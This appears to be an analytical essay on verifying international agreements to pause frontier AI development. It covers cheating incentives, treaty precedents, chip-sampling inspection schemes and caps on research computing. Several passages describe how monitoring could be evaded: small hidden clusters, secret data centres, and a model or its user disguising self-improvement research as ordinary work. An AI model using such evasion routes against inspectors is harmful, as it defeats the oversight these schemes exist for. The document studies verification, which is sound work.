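### Why rivals want proof

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to stop work on self-improving AI or to race. They could be companies or countries. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

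| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B both do best if both stop. But if A stops alone, B takes the lead and A still has to live with whatever B builds. If each expects the other to race, both will race and get a payoff of 2 instead of the 4 they would get if both stopped.

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B stopping. A can expect 4*p* from stopping and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so stopping is better for A only if *p* is above two-thirds. A promise from B may not make A that confident, but inspections might.

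With these numbers, neither side has a reason to cheat once it trusts the other. But a government that badly wanted the lead might value racing alone at 5 instead of 3. It would then gain by cheating even if it knew its rival had stopped, and only the chance of getting caught would deter it. If A cheats and B notices in time to start racing again, A gets 2. With a probability *d* of detection in time, cheating is worth 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 4 A gets by complying if *d* is above one-third. Inspectors can therefore miss many cases and still deter cheating, as long as they catch more than a third in time.

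*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) develops a much fuller version of the second game for two countries. Both gain from mutual restraint but are tempted to advance in secret, and they may still race even when an agreement would be better for everyone. Gan finds that cooperation is possible when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

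In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. It expects it would slow down or pause if there were systems for checking compliance and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It would not stop alone, because that would only change who was in the lead. Anthropic says a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but the essay leaves all three open.

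Anthropic thinks limits on AI development would be hard to verify. It says training runs use general-purpose equipment and are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that a developer who continued in secret could take the lead.

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) agrees with Anthropic's warning but says the company understated both the risks and the barriers. The word "China" does not appear in Anthropic's essay, though a global pause would require China's participation. Goldstein doubts that China would join and sees its interest in safeguards as largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. He also argues that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the chip supply chain.

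The point about China is fair, since the essay refers only to laboratories "in multiple countries". Goldstein is less careful in describing the risks. He expects the time between innovations to shrink from months to "literally seconds", but he doesn't account for how long it takes to train a large model.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, recalls that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it used safety to slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. A simpler criticism is that the company's offer commits it to nothing until somebody builds the means of verification. Anthropic has promised research on that, but letting rivals' inspectors into its own data centres first would be a better test of its sincerity.

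In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The obstacles to slowing down include competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from Trump, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

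The companies have since begun to discuss what they would measure. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, and wrote that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect pretraining loss, for example, so a company could presumably stay within the limit while it trained its models to do better research. If each company measured its own loss, its rivals would also still need proof that the measurement was accurate.

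### What a missile treaty could check

Anthropic's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles' destruction and could return at short notice. For 13 years they also watched the gates of one missile plant in each country. The treaty also banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites.

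By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building and deploying a banned missile.

Inspectors under the INF Treaty counted missiles but did not track nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks that material to check that countries aren't diverting uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses. Its inspectors take the amount of material a plant had at the start, add what it received, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with what is there.

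| Tool | Use in nuclear verification | Equivalent for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Lists of missiles, bases and material | Lists of chips, data centres and training runs | A country can leave a data centre off the list |
| Inspection | Comparing a site with the list | Checking chips' serial numbers and looking for tampering | The same chip can do permitted or banned work |
| Monitoring at the factory | Watching what leaves a missile plant | Tracking new chips from the few companies that make them | Countries already own many chips |
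| Material accounting | Finding missing uranium or plutonium | Checking that declared work accounts for all the chips' time | Small experiments fit within the measurement error |
| Satellites | Finding silos and bases | Finding large data centres | A picture can't show what the chips are doing |

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile, so an inspector who found one after the deadline had found a violation. Finding a chip would probably not prove a violation of an AI agreement, because most proposals let countries keep their chips and use them for permitted work. The IAEA's job is more like verifying an AI agreement. As Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and how the operators arrange them.

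### Logs, samples and power meters

Shavit's paper was the first detailed plan for checking that large training runs follow rules, and much of the later work on verification builds on it.

1. Countries that make chips track who owns each one.
2. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and calculates a short code from the copy. The timing is random so that the developer can't swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
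3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, which includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. An inspector picks chips at random, reads the codes and asks for the transcripts that would produce the same weights.
5. The two sides rerun samples of the declared training under secure conditions. Repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original run. If the samples match, the inspector can check whether the training followed the rules.

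Inspecting a sample of chips can easily catch a big training run because the run uses so many of them. If an owner has 100,000 H100s, a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4% of them for a year, and Shavit calculated that inspecting some 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching it. A run the size of GPT-3's, at 3.14 × 10²³ operations, would need only ten chips for a year, so inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 for the same chance. Shavit estimated that catching runs of around 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million chips would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

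Shavit's plan assumes chips with security features that many existing ones lack, and it covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore treat verification as two problems. The first is checking that declared work matches its owner's description, and the second is checking that there is no undeclared work, whether on known chips or in a hidden data centre. A cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker, and even perfect records from the known chips would not reveal work at a hidden site.

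Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence that could back one another up. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do. Devices on the cables between chips could compare the traffic with the declared work, and sensors such as power meters could show whether the chips were doing more than their owner had reported. The other three layers would come from whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

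Companies will not want a rival's inspectors to see their weights or code. One answer is Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that can let an inspector's test run on a developer's encrypted model and release only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology non-profit. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, which is a serious weakness when the inspected party is a government with physical access to the chips.

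### Draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to put such limits into legal form. It took some of its principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A more detailed draft came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

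The treaty's limits are strict enough that they would forbid anyone to train another model like the openly available DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The draft also bans some research, a step it calls "controversial and normally a bad idea". The reason given is that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, inspectors who began by looking for clusters of 16 chips would have to look for clusters of five a year later and single chips within three years. After that they would have to monitor home computers, which the ban is meant to prevent.

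Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up benefits from AI and America's lead in it, and that governments could abuse the monitoring. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but could extend to disrupting a project, so sabotage would remain the last resort, as it is under Hendrycks's deterrence scheme.

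*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a system in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Withholding a key would work much faster than sanctions. It would also let any signatory hurt a rival that had done nothing wrong, if the same chips ran the rival's ordinary AI services.

### Why self-improvement is harder to check

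Treaties can limit large training runs because they need so many chips. An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 40% of that is useful work, the chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days.

| Work | Operations | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| A very large training run | 10²⁶ | 32,000 for 90 days |
| A run at MIRI's upper limit | 10²⁴ | 320 for 90 days |
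| A research experiment | 10²² | About 3 for 90 days |
| The experiments that introduced the transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1 for 28 hours |

Newer chips make the problem worse. Shavit assumed that later chips would be three times as fast, in which case the large run would need about 11,000 chips and the research experiment just one.

The 32,000 chips would together draw more than 20 megawatts, not counting cooling, while three chips fit in one server. Extending Shavit's sampling method to an experiment of 10²² operations would require about 760,000 inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 chips, or seven or eight per chip. This assumes the experiment runs on a chip the inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which is about limits on research itself, describes clusters of around eight H100s as "effectively undetectable".

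Much of automated research consists of agents reading papers, planning experiments and writing code, rather than training models. An agent that improves its own harness may need no training run. Chips run this work much as they run answers to customers' questions, so an inspector could tell the two apart only by examining what the model reads and writes. Software could do that automatically, but a model or its user might disguise the work.

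Automation would also remove many of the potential witnesses. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence-gathering the most effective ways to find a secret project, and estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many. Once AI can do the research, though, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a good enough model, and only a few people have to know about it. MIRI's draft was meant to take effect before such AI existed. It warns that afterwards governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Given how much research AI already does at Anthropic, there may not be much time left before that point.

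A discovery made on three chips still has to work at full size, and many don't. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of every training run on monitored clusters and look for undisclosed methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest secret research, and the inspectors could stop the developer from using it there. Inspectors who missed a discovery might therefore still catch its use. These reviews wouldn't help if the developer had a secret data centre big enough for the final training run.

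### A cap on research computing

Inspectors could limit the total computing that each developer uses for research instead of looking for individual experiments. A cap of 1,000 H100s would allow a company about 310 experiments of 10²² operations each every 90 days, while a cap of 32 would allow about ten.

When inspectors know the company and the building, they can check total computing use more easily than a list of experiments, but the check is only as reliable as the accounting. If they can measure the use of a 100,000-chip data centre to within 1%, the error is equivalent to 1,000 chips. A company allowed to use 1,000 chips for research could then use 2,000 without inspectors being sure.

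In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at how much such a cap would have slowed past research. He traced 36 innovations behind two families of open models, Llama and DeepSeek, and estimated the computing used in the papers that introduced them. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Nine took a negligible number of operations, though testing some of these at scale took a lot of hardware.

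These figures understate the computing power the research used, because they leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale. But researchers working under a cap would waste less. Barnett also found that the hardware used for new innovations was roughly doubling each year. On that trend, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028, so a cap at that level might slow progress by then.

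The effect of a cap also depends on how well AI models doing research can make up for scarce chips by choosing better experiments. If Opus 5.5's advantage over human experts on TasteVal carried over to frontier research, a company using it and capped at 1,000 chips could get as much out of them as human experts would from 2,300.

Such limits, and the checks on them, would burden legitimate users. A university group with 64 H100s, worth about $2 million at the price MIRI uses, would exceed the treaty's limit and have to move its work to a monitored facility. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, so someone would have to decide what counts as AI research. Safety researchers would compete with everyone else for the same allowance. A company could disguise research as customer service, so inspectors might also want to use software to scan customers' conversations.

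Shavit suggests exempting some chips for education and small-scale research, which would reduce these burdens but also make violations easier to hide. Legal penalties might reduce frontier research more than the cap would. Scher guesses that criminalizing this research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls that figure speculative and warns that governments could use the same monitoring for political repression.

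A cap on research computing therefore looks like a reasonable way to slow companies that already let inspectors in, but it would be almost useless as proof that nobody anywhere is using AI to improve AI.

### What could be verified soon

An agreement between companies in the same country would be the quickest to set up, because their government could require them to admit inspectors. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspections wouldn't need new technology, and neither would whistleblower channels, interviews or signed statements from employees in different departments. America's financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

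Countries could soon declare their largest data centres, track new chips from the factory and use their intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites. If they cooperated, these measures could give them fair confidence that nobody was using 32,000 chips on a banned training run. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No country has ever used that right, which weakens it as a precedent.

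Methods for finding out exactly what a rival's declared chips are doing, without learning its secrets, will take longer to develop. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states could get around the chip features, cable taps and sensors until engineers have developed them much further.

No one has a reliable way to find a few chips running experiments in secret, or to prove that a small hidden data centre doesn't exist. Testing finished models only partly makes up for this. An unexplained gain in ability might be a sign of secret research, but inspectors would need access to the model, and no test can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

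An agreement based on the available checks would also weaken over time. In Gan's main example, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up with its rival's frozen models. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating when the pause began, but less than six if it started two years later. Cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. The inputs are assumptions about a hypothetical race, so the dates themselves mean little. But *Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year pause, and by Gan's numbers an agreement would last only about half that long even if monitoring cost half as much.
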